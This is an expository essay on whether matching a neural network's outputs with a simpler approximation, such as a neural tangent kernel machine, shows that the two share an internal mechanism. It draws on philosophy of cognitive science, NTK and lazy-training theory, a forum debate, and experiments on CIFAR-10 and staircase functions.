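# Whether matching a model's predictions with a simpler approximation shows that it uses the same internal mechanisms

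## Matching outputs and sharing a mechanism

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through successive layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. A large network has too many weights for anyone to work out how it reaches an answer by reading them. Researchers therefore often build a simpler model that gives nearly the same outputs and study that instead.

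Here, the *original* is the network and the *approximation* is the simpler model. They have a *predictive match* when their outputs agree on some stated set of inputs. A model's *mechanism* consists of the intermediate quantities it computes and how each causes the next, up to the output. An approximation has *mechanistic faithfulness* if it reproduces the original's mechanism as well as its outputs. Researchers may be tempted to infer faithfulness from a predictive match because the match is easy to measure and faithfulness is hard to measure.

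### The inference and its missing premise

Matching a model's outputs with a simpler approximation does not by itself show that the two share a mechanism, because the model could produce the same outputs in a different way. That conclusion requires the further premise that the approximation would not have matched if the mechanisms had differed.

That premise can hold more or less strongly, and probability theory gives a way to say how much a match is worth:

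odds of a shared mechanism after the match = odds before the match × P(match, if the mechanism is shared) ÷ P(match, if the mechanisms differ)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a match if the approximation is faithful, divided by the probability of a match if it uses a different mechanism. Suppose a faithful approximation is certain to match, and one with a different mechanism, fitted to match, would succeed nine times in ten. The ratio is then 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11. A match would raise a 50% initial probability that the approximation is faithful to only about 53%, and a 20% initial probability to about 22%. If a different mechanism would match only once in a hundred tries, the ratio is 100, and the same initial probabilities rise to about 99% and 96%.

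Fitting an approximation to a model's outputs pushes the ratio towards one, because an approximation with many adjustable parameters can match many different models, and its match with any one of them is unsurprising. Repeated matches also add less evidence than they seem to, because an approximation with a different mechanism that passes one batch of test inputs will usually pass the next batch from the same source. Ten matches at a ratio of 1.11 would multiply the odds of a shared mechanism by nearly 2.9 only if they were independent.

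The probability of a match when the mechanisms differ is hard to estimate, because nobody has a list of all the different mechanisms. In practice, a researcher builds one and checks whether it also matches. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, a philosophical essay on computational models of human thinking, points out that if any procedure computes a function, indefinitely many do, so there are always more candidates. He counts data as relevant to a choice between theories only if the data favour one theory over another, but admits that he has no argument for this rule. The likelihood form gives an argument for it, because the ratio is exactly one when every rival predicts the data equally well.

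Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the same data, which here would favor the approximation, since it is simpler by design. Buller is wary of this preference and cites a memory experiment that Sternberg published in 1966. People saw a list of one to six digits and then had to say whether a given digit had been on it. The efficient procedure is to search the remembered list and stop on finding the digit. Reaction times rose with the length of the list but did not depend on the digit's position, which suggests that people searched the whole list every time. Both procedures give the same answers, but searching the whole list fits the reaction times better. A trained network need not use the most efficient procedure either.

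### Grades of predictive match

People use "match" for claims of different strength. The weakest is *equal accuracy*, where both models get the same share of answers right. Two classifiers that are each right on 90 images out of 100 may have no failed images in common, and then they agree on only 80.

*Equal labels input by input* is a stronger claim, since the models must then make the same mistakes. But their scores may still differ. Most classifiers compute a score for every label and answer with the label that has the highest score. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, calls the scores soft predictions and the answers hard predictions. Two models may both answer "cat" when one gives it a score of 51% and the other 99%. *Equal output values* means that the scores also agree.

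All of these depend heavily on which inputs are compared. In a puzzle of Flanagan's that Buller discusses, a computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. The rule "repeat the input" matches the first five outputs exactly but gives 6 instead of 126 for the sixth. The formula (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n fits all six and correctly predicts 727 for the input 7. The same problem arises with networks. Klabunde and colleagues warn that high agreement may only reflect easy inputs, and that differences tend to appear on inputs that are *out of distribution*, meaning unlike those on which the models were trained.

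The strongest grade of match is equality on every possible input. The two models then compute the same function, so no test of outputs can tell them apart, but they may still use different mechanisms. If two networks differ in their outputs, they must also differ at some hidden layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. But the survey stresses that networks with similar outputs may have quite dissimilar hidden layers.

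### Features, readouts and kernels

A *feature* is a quantity that a model computes from the input on the way to the output, such as the value of one hidden unit or a weighted combination of several. The *readout* is the rule that combines the features into the output. In the simplest case it is a weighted sum:

f(x) = a₁φ₁(x) + a₂φ₂(x) + … + aₘφₘ(x)

Here each φ is a feature and each a is a readout weight. Different features with different readout weights can produce the same output. A feature equal to 2x with a weight of 3 gives 6x, and so does a feature equal to 3x with a weight of 2. Some such differences are far from trivial, but this one is only a change of scale, which many measures of *representational similarity* ignore. These measures score how alike the hidden activations of two models are over the same inputs.

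Ordinary training changes the features and the readout together. The change in the features is called *feature learning*. In a *frozen-feature model*, the designer fixes the features before training starts, for instance by leaving the early layers at their random starting weights, and training changes only the readout.

A *kernel* is a function k(x, x′) that scores how similar two inputs are. A *kernel machine* keeps its training inputs x₁, …, xₙ and predicts by a weighted sum of similarities to them:

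f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + α₂k(x, x₂) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ)

This is equivalent to the weighted sum of features above if the kernel multiplies the features of the two inputs and adds up the products, even though it looks like comparison with remembered examples rather than a layered network. In that case, k(x, x′) = φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + … + φₘ(x)φₘ(x′). Substituting this into the prediction and collecting the terms that multiply each φⱼ(x) gives the readout weights aⱼ = α₁φⱼ(x₁) + … + αₙφⱼ(xₙ). A kernel machine with a fixed kernel is therefore a frozen-feature model in another notation, though sometimes with infinitely many features. The kernel can even come from a network, as with the *tangent kernel*, whose features are the gradients of a network's output with respect to its weights.

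When a kernel machine with a fixed kernel matches a trained network's outputs, the match alone doesn't show whether the network also kept its features fixed and learned only how to combine them.

### A table and a carry

Finding out whether a model and its approximation share a mechanism requires examining the model's internals or changing them. In an *intervention*, the experimenter sets an internal quantity to a chosen value and observes the effect on the output. Switching off a hidden unit is a crude intervention. A finer one, the interchange intervention, replaces the quantity's value with the value it had on a different input.

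Two machines can add single digits correctly using different mechanisms. One looks up the answer in a table with 100 entries, one for each ordered pair of digits from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9. The other follows a rule, using a dial with positions 0 to 9. It starts the dial at the first digit and moves it forward one position for each unit of the second digit. If the dial passes from 9 to 0, the machine sets a carry to 1; otherwise the carry stays at 0. The answer is ten times the carry plus the final position. For 7 + 5, the dial moves through 8, 9, 0, 1 and 2, the carry becomes 1, and the answer is 12.

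The machines agree on all 100 possible pairs, so this is a match of the strongest grade. But damage in one place affects them differently. Overwriting the table's entry for 7 + 5 spoils only that answer. Even 5 + 7 stays correct, because it has its own entry. Holding the carry at 0 turns the answer to 7 + 5 into 2 and similarly spoils the answers to all 45 pairs that sum to ten or more. The other 55 answers stay correct.

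The 45 errors show that many answers depend on a single quantity. The table contains no such quantity. Someone could reproduce the pattern by corrupting 45 table entries, but a single change to the rule produces all 45 errors.

### Weak and strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists met this problem when they began writing programs to model human thought. In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, Pylyshyn (1984) calls two processes weakly equivalent when they have the same input-output behaviour. Strong equivalence also requires them to use the same algorithm. The table and the dial are only weakly equivalent.

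A common complaint was that psychology observes only behaviour and so can never establish more than weak equivalence. Pylyshyn replies that different kinds of behaviour play different parts in a theory. A model should produce the answers people give, but it should account for their reaction times by the way it works, because those times indicate how much processing the answers required. A program that printed a predicted reaction time beside each answer would not be an adequate model, however well the predictions fitted. Similarly, requiring an approximation to match more of a network's outputs makes the test more demanding, but the test still compares only outputs.

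Pylyshyn proposes comparing how the number of steps varies with the input. Looking up an entry in the addition table can take the same time for every pair, while the dial needs more steps the larger the second digit is, so timing them could distinguish the two. He calls agreement in this respect complexity equivalence, and treats it as necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence. The example supports this, since a table with a built-in delay proportional to the second digit would match the dial's timing, but overwriting an entry would still make only one answer wrong.

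The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a table. Its programmers have stored every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which at least one party makes sense throughout. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin that way, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After the interrogator replies, it searches again for conversations that match the whole exchange so far. The machine answers sensibly whatever the interrogator types, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced. He does not think intelligence requires human-like processing, however. He also imagines Martians who behave as people do but work on quite different internal principles,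 and thinks it chauvinist to deny that they are intelligent.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami disputes the argument and attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. That dispute is about what makes something intelligent. The 100 sums already establish the narrower point that a lookup procedure and a reasoning procedure can give the same answers, and this point doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence.

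Size is a more serious difficulty for applying Block's example to real models. *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block's later restatement, grants that the machine is logically possible but not physically possible, because the number of conversations is too vast. A model could easily store a hundred entries, but when the possible inputs vastly outnumber anything it could store, a match across a wide sample of new inputs makes a pure table very improbable. The likelihood ratio against a table is then high, though it may still be close to one against another compact rule.

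### When the match is enough

For some purposes, matching outputs is enough. Block remarks that if a hospital wants a machine that detects pneumonia, what matters is how well it does so, not whether it does so as a person would. An approximation that takes little compute and predicts a network's outputs on the inputs its users actually send is useful in the same way. This seems right as long as the inputs stay the same and nobody alters the network. The match does not cover what the network will do after an edit to its weights or on an unfamiliar kind of input.

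Flanagan goes further in the passage that Buller criticises. He compares the formula above with a variant that ends in + (2n − n) instead of + n, and suggests that both should count as genuine explanations of the computer's behaviour. Buller objects that the two formulas are incompatible hypotheses about which states the computer passes through. He holds that two procedures are strongly equivalent only if their intermediate states correspond one to one and occur in corresponding order, and the two formulas don't meet this condition.

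Flanagan still has a point, because whether two systems share a mechanism depends on how finely one describes their steps. Under Pylyshyn's complexity equivalence, a fixed series of steps without branches or loops may count as a single step, so the detour through 2n − n makes no difference, but a loop whose length varies with the input does. Cooper and Peebles (2015) recall that Marr criticized early AI work for neglecting the difference between what a program did and how it did it, but how a program works can itself be described at several levels. Chalmers argues in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* that a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure, under some grouping of its physical states into types. A coarser or finer grouping can change which systems count as alike.

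The table and the dial do the same thing if we describe them only as "adding two digits", but even two dials from the same workshop differ if we describe their metal parts in enough detail. Anyone who claims that two models share a mechanism therefore has to specify which quantities are supposed to correspond. If they specify the carry, one intervention can test the claim.

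## A very wide network and its tangent kernel

The case that a kernel machine shares a neural network's mechanism is strongest when the network is extremely wide, meaning that its hidden layers have very many units. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) that gradient descent, the usual training method, trains such a network almost exactly as it would train a kernel machine with a fixed kernel. They proved this result about the outputs by analyzing the network's internals, so the proof can support a claim about mechanism.

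### From a network to a linear model

Let f(x; w) be the output of a network with weights w on an input x, and let w₀ be the random weights it starts with. The gradient ∇f(x; w₀) lists, for each weight, how fast the output on x would change if that weight changed. If training moves the weights only a little, then to first order

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The right-hand side may depend on x in a complicated way, but it depends on w in a straight line. It is therefore a frozen-feature model. Its features are the entries of φ(x) = ∇f(x; w₀), and its readout weights are the displacements w − w₀. The tangent kernel is therefore

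K(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′)

A high value means that a change of weights that raises the output on x also tends to raise it on x′.

Suppose training minimises half the sum of squared errors on inputs x₁, …, xₙ with targets y₁, …, yₙ. At each small step, gradient descent adds to the weights a multiple of every φ(xᵢ), in proportion to the error yᵢ − f(xᵢ) that remains. The output on any input x then changes at the rate

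K(x, x₁)(y₁ − f(x₁)) + … + K(x, xₙ)(yₙ − f(xₙ))

This holds for any network, provided one recomputes K from the current weights at every moment. In the linear model K stays fixed, so training is ordinary linear regression on the gradient features and has an exact solution. If the output starts at zero and the n × n table of similarities between training inputs has an inverse K⁻¹, the finished predictor is

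f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ), with α = K⁻¹y

*Finding features in neural networks with the empirical NTK* gives the same formula for networks that are much wider than they are deep and whose starting weights have a scale of 1/√width.

Suppose two training inputs have targets 1 and 0, and each has similarity 1 to itself and 0.5 to the other. Solving for the coefficients gives α₁ = 4/3 and α₂ = −2/3, which fit both targets exactly. For a new input with similarity 0.8 to the first input and 0.4 to the second, the prediction is 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.8.

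For a network with one hidden layer of N units, the kernel has a simple form. Let unit j compute hⱼ(x) = σ(wⱼ · x), where σ is a fixed nonlinear function with slope σ′, and let the output be (a₁h₁(x) + … + a_N h_N(x))/√N. Taking gradients with respect to both sets of weights shows that K(x, x′) is the average over all units of

hⱼ(x)hⱼ(x′) + aⱼ² σ′(wⱼ · x) σ′(wⱼ · x′) (x · x′)

The first term comes from the readout weights aⱼ and the second from the weights into the hidden units. An average over very many random units hardly varies between draws, so in the limit one can compute K from a formula without building a network.

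### How the output moves while the hidden units barely do

A very wide network can learn even though its hidden units barely change, because many small changes add up in the output. Suppose a network has 10,000 hidden units with values of about 1 and readout weights of +1 or −1. The output scale 1/√N is then 1/100. If every unit changes by 0.01 in the direction of its readout weight, the changes add up to 100, and the output moves by 1. With a million units and a scale of 1/1,000, a change of 0.001 in each unit moves the output by the same amount.

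The changes need to be aligned because, with random signs, they would mostly cancel and the output would typically move by only about 0.01. Gradient descent aligns them because the gradient of the output with respect to unit j is aⱼ/√N, which has the same sign as the readout weight aⱼ. This gradient also shrinks as the network widens.

These small changes still matter causally, since resetting all 10,000 units to their starting values would undo everything the changes contribute to the output. But the way the hidden layer represents inputs stays nearly fixed. Averaging hⱼ(x)hⱼ(x′) over the units measures how similar the layer's representations of two inputs are. In the example, this average typically changes by a few ten-thousandths, and no unit has come to detect anything new.

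### Lazy training and feature learning

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2019) calls this behaviour lazy training and attributes it to the scale of the output. Width causes it only through its effect on that scale. When a large factor multiplies the output, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, and the first-order expansion stays accurate throughout training. With a smaller factor, the weights have to change more, the features change as well, and the network is in the feature-learning regime.

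A model with two weights can be in either regime. Let f(x) = s(uv − 1)x, where ux is a hidden unit, v is its readout weight and s is the output scale. Both weights start at 1, so the output starts at zero. If the target is f(x) = x, training must bring s(uv − 1) to 1, and by symmetry it keeps u and v equal. With s = 1, both weights end at √2, or about 1.414, so the hidden unit grows by 41%. With s = 100, both end at about 1.005, so the hidden unit grows by only 0.5%. The two trained models give the same output on every input. The hidden unit in this example can only change in scale, while training can also change what units in larger networks respond to.

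The wide network above becomes lazy because it divides its sum by √N. If it divided by N, a change of 1 in the output would require a change of about 1 in each unit, however many units there were. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu work out which combinations of output scale, starting weights and learning rate give a stable limit, and find some in which the hidden units keep changing appreciably even at infinite width. They also prove that, in the family of scalings they study, any stable limit in which the network learns either changes the features or trains as a kernel machine, but not both.

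So an infinitely wide network is not necessarily a kernel machine. But the limit in which features change is much harder to compute. The forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features* points out that Yang could run experiments only on networks with very few layers or with linear units, and that his scaling differs from the one people use in practice.

### Conditioning on the data

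A wide network also becomes a kernel machine under a different way of fitting data. One can draw all the weights at random many times and favour the draws whose outputs agree with the training data, rather than adjusting a single set of weights. Statisticians call this conditioning, and they call the distribution of networks before it the prior and the distribution after it the posterior.

In the limit of infinite width, the prior is a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. In *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*, Pleiss and Cunningham explain how this affects the hidden layer. If the hidden units are fixed and only the readout weights are drawn at random, the outputs are normally distributed. Apart from a constant, their covariance on two inputs x and x′ is the average of hⱼ(x)hⱼ(x′), which is the first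 term of the tangent kernel above.

In a narrow network this average differs from draw to draw. Conditioning on the data can therefore make some hidden layers more probable than others, and the posterior prediction mixes many kernels in proportions that depend on the data. As the width grows, the average converges to the same value for all draws. In the limit, conditioning doesn't change the hidden layer's kernel, and the prediction comes from a kernel machine with that one fixed kernel.

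Pleiss and Cunningham illustrate the loss by fitting a noisy step function. They use a deep Gaussian process, a layered model in which a single hidden unit can represent any function, so extra width adds no capacity. At width 1, the model fits the jump, and its kernel adapts by treating inputs near the jump as less related than inputs further away. As the width grows to 16, 256 and infinity, the kernel gradually becomes the same everywhere and the fit gets worse. They note that Neal, who first proved the limit for networks with one hidden layer, called it "disappointing" because its hidden units represent no hidden features.

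### The forum dispute

In 2021, users of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked forums where people discuss AI, argued at length about these limits. The user interstice had written *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features*, where NTK stands for neural tangent kernel and GP for Gaussian process. The post takes its main arguments from Yang. In both limits the hidden units keep the functions they started with, so a unit that detects cars would have to exist already in the random network, which the post calls extremely unlikely. Such a model would also gain little from transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task learns another from fewer examples, because it has no new features to carry over.

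The main objector, a user called johnswentworth, first suspected that the argument covered only a single step of gradient descent, but accepted the result when interstice pointed out that it holds after any number of steps. He still doubted the interpretation, because researchers often find a network's features in combinations of units, and the theorem might allow those combinations to change.

interstice replied that adding units together does not help, because the sum is large to begin with. In a network with 100 million units, for example, adding up 10,000 of them gives a total of about 100 in size, which training can change by only about 1. But johnswentworth had in mind combinations chosen to pick out changes that go together, and interstice conceded that some of these do move by a fixed amount at any width. The weighted sum that forms the output is one of them. interstice suspected,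 without having a proof, that the combinations built from the output's own gradients account for all of them.

Johnswentworth was right that the theorem allows some combinations to change. In the one-layer example, however, the hidden layer moves along a direction set by its random initial readout, and the similarities between inputs barely change, which falls far short of learning a car detector.

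He also argued that matching predictions were evidence of a shared mechanism. Kernel models had performed about as well as networks on the tasks people had tried, and he took this as strong evidence that the kernel captures everything important about a network, at least on its original task. He reasoned that if kernels learn no features, then features have nothing to do with good performance, and transfer learning must work for some unrelated reason. He found it more plausible that people were misreading the theorem.

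interstice answered that the comparisons came from fairly simple tasks and did not address features at all. This seems correct, since similar accuracy is the weakest grade of match and a frozen-feature model may well reach it on an easy task. Later in the comments on the post, interstice described a study that compared finite networks with their own tangent kernels. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the accuracies differed by only 0.5%, though the gap was larger on harder images. Yet even on MNIST the network's weights strayed substantially from the path that the kernel model predicted. Johnswentworth said that this moved him moderately towards the view that tangent kernels learn no features.

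A gap in accuracy is also ambiguous evidence. *Infinite Width Models That Work* (2024) attributes part of infinite-width models' weak performance to the simple form of gradient descent they assume, and reports closing the gap with an infinite-width limit based on a more modern optimiser.

On transfer, interstice weakened the claim from "cannot" to "the minimal amount possible". A kernel model can start the new task from the function it learned on the old one, but this helps only if eyes correlate with the output in the same way in both tasks. If the sign of the new targets were flipped, starting from the old function would hurt. A network with an eye detector could handle the flip by reversing a readout weight.

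Johnswentworth had asked for a more direct test, in which someone would look for features in a network trained in the kernel regime, with the tools people use on ordinary networks. Neither of them reported such an experiment.

### Mingard's view: features as compression

Mingard, who researches why neural networks generalise, accepted that kernels have no learned features but disputed what follows from this. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a post explaining his work, describes the thought experiment behind his view, in which all of a network's weights are drawn at random, repeatedly, until one draw classifies every training image correctly. Mingard claims that ordinary training selects functions with roughly the same probabilities as this procedure would. The procedure would take far too long to run, so he estimates its probabilities using the Gaussian-process limit.

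Mingard then argues that feature learning adds nothing to a network's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the data equally well. Drawing the early layers at random, freezing them and sampling only the last layer should give the same distribution of functions as sampling the whole network, as long as one discards early layers that cannot fit the data.

Sampling a whole network until it fits the data can give different results from freezing a random hidden layer and redrawing only the readout until it fits. Suppose there are two equally likely hidden layers, and random readout weights fit the data once in 10 tries with the first and once in 1,000 tries with the second. Sampling the whole network yields the first hidden layer 100 times as often as the second, while redrawing only the readout yields each half the time. The methods agree if the second also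 redraws the hidden layer after every failure, but then the data affect which features are selected. At infinite width the difference disappears because every draw has the same kernel.

Mingard thinks networks learn features because doing so lets them be small. A very wide network has enough random features to represent the right function even if its early layers stay random, but a network just wide enough to represent that function has to train those layers. He thinks ResNet18, an image classifier, has to learn features because its layers are at least a hundred times narrower than its inputs, which have about 200,000 numbers each.

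Mingard's opponent in the thread doubted that three procedures would make the same functions more likely: widening a network and training its last layer, redrawing all its weights, and training it by gradient descent. A kernel model can imitate a car detector on the training images by adding up a huge number of random functions, but the imitation may be more fragile on new images than a real detector. Mingard replied that gradient descent probably does the same thing in very wide networks. He granted that which functions are more likely varies somewhat with width, and he called his overall position a conjecture that should be settled by rigorously comparing randomly sampled and normally trained networks of finite width. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (Göring, London and colleagues), a more recent paper that Mingard co-authored, attributes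 the advantage of networks over kernel methods to learned features.

Mingard also made an argument that does not depend on this conjecture. A Gaussian process is a collapsed version of a network and contains no information about the weights in each layer, so its lack of learned features does not show that a wide network with the same outputs has none. He thought that the hidden layers of an infinitely wide network might still change under random sampling. Pleiss and Cunningham's result counts against that possibility because it shows that conditioning leaves the hidden layer's own kernel unchanged.

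### Why the inference holds in the lazy limit

The same kind of reasoning justifies treating the tangent kernel as a faithful account of a lazy network. Jacot and colleagues prove that, at a fixed depth and in the limit of infinite width, the kernel has a fixed value at the start of training and keeps it throughout. In the example with 10,000 units, suppose that the weights into each unit form a list of length 1 and move by 0.01. The combined list of weights then has length 100 and moves a distance of 1. At a million units, the combined list has length 1,000 and still moves a distance of 1. The total movement stays bounded while the length of the combined list grows, so the relative movement goes to zero and the first-order expansion becomes exact.

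The very wide network's predictions match those of its tangent kernel because its weights and features barely move during training. The theorem bounds this movement, and that bound rules out new features whether or not anyone compares outputs.

It also specifies which quantities correspond. When the kernel machine has coefficients α₁, …, αₙ, the lazy network's weights have moved by

w − w₀ = α₁φ(x₁) + … + αₙφ(xₙ)

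If the network works as a linear readout of fixed gradient features, then an intervention that doubles the displacement of its weights should double the change in its output. Before this intervention, the two-weight models with s = 100 and s = 1 give the same output for every input. Doubling the displacement raises the slope of the output from 1 to about 2.005 when s = 100, close to the predicted 2, but to about 2.34 when s = 1.

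Real networks have finite width, and the theorem can't be used to tell whether a particular one is wide enough. As interstice noted in the comments on the post, closeness to the limit depends on the ratio of depth to width, and people who build larger networks usually increase both. So one has to measure how far a given network's weights have moved and whether its kernel has changed.

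## Fixed kernels and trained networks on images and on staircase functions

The theorem about infinitely wide networks doesn't show how closely a fixed kernel matches a network used in practice. To test this, researchers compute the kernel of a network's infinitely wide version, fit a kernel machine with it, and train the ordinary network on the same data. Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

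### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) gave the first efficient method for computing the exact tangent kernel of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. They compared these kernels with networks that had 1,024 filters per layer. To keep the comparison fair, they left out common aids such as data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Their best kernel used an 11-layer design that averages the last layer's activations over all positions before the readout. It reached 77.43% accuracy, against 82.92% for the network with the same design.

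The experiments compared only accuracy. Two models with these accuracies could give the same label on anywhere from 60.35% to 94.51% of the test images. Arora and colleagues also prove a much stronger match, that the network's output on any given test input almost certainly lies within a chosen tolerance of the kernel machine's. But the proof covers fully connected networks, where every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, and it requires the network's width to grow with the number of training examples.

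Comparing accuracies across depths is more informative than comparing them at a single depth. Without the averaging step, going from 3 layers to 21 raised the networks' accuracy from 59.97% to 75.57%, while the kernels' accuracy stayed between 64% and about 66%. The kernel was more accurate than the network at 6 layers but less accurate at 11. Someone who tested only near the depth where the network overtook the kernel would have found almost equal accuracies and missed how differently the two respond to added layers.

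In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) compared three designs and trained the networks with a small constant learning rate. The ranges below cover two ways of scaling the weights.

| Design | Network | Tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 46–48% | 58% |
| Convolutional, 8 layers, no averaging | 57–61% | 67% |
| Convolutional, 8 layers, with averaging | 80–81% | 77% |

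They also tried changes that greatly altered these gaps. Averaging the outputs of 64 separately trained fully connected networks raised accuracy to 58%, the same as the kernel's. The single networks had therefore trailed mainly because of random variation between training runs, which the kernel machine averages out. For the convolutional networks without averaging, penalising large weights and stopping training early raised accuracy from 61% to 76%, well above the kernel's. In the third design, a preprocessing step that reduces correlations between pixels raised the kernel's accuracy from 77% to 83%, within two percentage points of networks given the same preprocessed images.

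Later kernels came closer to trained networks. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) reports 89% accuracy, matching AlexNet, a well-known image network from 2012. That kernel corresponds to an infinitely wide network in which only the last layer learns. Lee and colleagues cite a kernel by Shankar and colleagues that reached 89.8%, but note that no finite network corresponds to it and that its designers tuned it on the test set. In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023), Adlam, Lee and colleagues used augmentation to expand the training set twentyfold, to a million images, and reached 91.2%, then the record for a pure kernel method.

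These later results are also accuracies, and don't measure how often a kernel and a network give the same label. Accuracy reveals little about mechanism, since Shankar's kernel scores nearly 90% on CIFAR-10 without being the limit of any network.

### Shifted images

Lee and colleagues also ran a more direct test of mechanism. When an image moves sideways, the activations in a convolutional network's hidden layers move with it, a property called equivariance. A network without the averaging step could use equivariance to recognise an object in a new position, but in the limit of infinite width, equivariance provably has no effect on the output. If such a network benefits from equivariance, it is therefore doing something its kernel cannot do.

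The experimenters shifted and cropped the test images by increasing amounts. A convolutional network with 512 filters per layer lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected network, which has no built-in way to handle shifts. A convolutional network with 128 filters per layer, trained with a penalty on large weights, lost accuracy much more slowly. Only the wider convolutional network behaved as the kernel theory predicts. The experimenters measured only accuracy, but they chose inputs on which the two mechanisms should give different results, so this is much stronger evidence than accuracy on ordinary test images.

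### What a staircase function is

Images are a poor place to look for the limits of fixed kernels, because nobody knows exactly which features the task requires. With an artificial function, the experimenter does know. Suppose each input is a list of numbers that are all +1 or −1, and the target is

f(z) = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃

When z₁ = z₂ = z₃ = 1, the target is 3, and changing z₃ to −1 lowers it to 1. Each term after the first multiplies the previous one by one new input, like another step on a staircase. More generally, a function has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one input that no earlier term contains.

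A network can learn such a function one step at a time. At first only z₁ is useful on its own, because the target averages 1 when z₁ is 1 and −1 when z₁ is −1, while z₂ and z₃ make no difference on average. But among inputs with z₁ = 1, the target is 1 + z₂ + z₂z₃, which averages 2 when z₂ is 1 and 0 when z₂ is −1. Once some hidden units respond to z₁, they can pick up the effect of z₂, and then that of z₃. If the target were z₁z₂z₃ alone, none of the three variables would affect the average on its own, so the network would have no first step to learn.

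A kernel machine with a fixed kernel cannot build on earlier steps in this way. If the target is a product of seven out of 30 inputs, there are 2,035,800 possible products, all uncorrelated. The limiting kernel of a fully connected network treats every input alike, so it cannot favour the right product. With n training examples, the machine's predictions are weighted sums of only n similarity functions. Averaged over all the products, these sums can capture at most n ÷ 2,035,800 of the variance, or about 1% for 20,000 examples.

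### The feature learning gap

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, measured how much networks gain over their kernels. They define the *feature learning gap* for m training examples as

Δ(m) = error of the tangent kernel machine − error of the network

where both models learn from the same m examples and the error is the average loss on new data. A positive gap means that the network predicts better.

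Their staircase function depended on eight of 30 inputs and had eight terms, the longest a product of seven inputs. The network was fully connected, with four hidden layers of 400 units. Up to about 1,000 examples, it did roughly as well as its kernel, but with more examples its error fell orders of magnitude below the kernel's. The same happened at around 1,000 examples on polynomials that depend on only three directions in a 20-dimensional input. They scaled the weights and learning rates in a way that lets features change at any width. Under this scaling, the number of examples the network needed to outperform its kernel did not depend on its width once it was wide enough.

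On CIFAR-10 they trained a wide residual network, a convolutional network whose blocks add their results to their inputs. Its learning curve was similar to its kernel's up to about 10,000 examples. They compared errors on all of these tasks but did not check whether the models made the same prediction on each input.

Göring and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to how well the starting kernel suits each target. The choice of kernel determines which patterns a kernel machine can learn from few examples and which require very many. Convolutional kernels need few examples to learn smooth, local patterns, which account for much of the difference between photographs. The long products in a staircase function require many more examples.

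With fewer than 10,000 training images, a fixed kernel does about as well as a network regardless of how the network works internally, so a match between them is little evidence of a shared mechanism (the likelihood ratio is close to one). On a staircase function with 20,000 examples, a kernel machine with fixed features could hardly match the network, so the network's low error is good evidence that its features have adapted to the task.

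### How much features change and whether the change helps

A simpler alternative to such comparisons would be to measure how far a network's features move during training. Göring and colleagues tested several of these measures by training networks on true labels and on shuffled ones. A large network can memorise shuffled labels, but nothing it learns from them will help on new data. A measure that picked out useful features should therefore give different results in the two cases.

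Their first measure compares the tangent kernel before and after training:

S = 1 − (similarity between the starting kernel and the final kernel)

The similarity is 1 when the two kernels are the same up to scale, so S is 0 if training has changed at most the kernel's scale. On CIFAR-10, S did not separate true labels from shuffled ones. On the staircase function it did, because it began to rise at around 3,000 examples for true labels only. But multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference, while the error on new data hardly changed.

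Multiplying the output pushes a network towards lazy training. But a completely lazy network would have had an error as large as the kernel's, which was much higher than this network's. This network therefore presumably still relied on learned features, even though S no longer distinguished it from a network trained on noise. S responds to useful features in some settings, but its value depends on a scale factor that has little to do with how well the network predicts.

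The second measure counts how many of the last hidden layer's main directions are needed to account for 95% of the network's output. A low count means that the network has concentrated its output in a few features. This count also failed to distinguish networks trained on true labels from those trained on shuffled ones, on both tasks. A variant that measures how well the main directions account for the true target closely tracked the error on new data. The variant works because it compares the features with the task, but it requires knowing the right answers.

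A third measure estimates how much a feature has a hidden dimension to itself rather than sharing it with others. With 20,000 staircase examples, the test loss was 0.0000002 for true labels and 6.4 for shuffled ones. The measure differed clearly between the two in the first layer, where a few inputs stood out under true labels, but this pattern disappeared in deeper layers. The pattern also depended on the output scale, and only someone who already knew which inputs mattered could have checked it.

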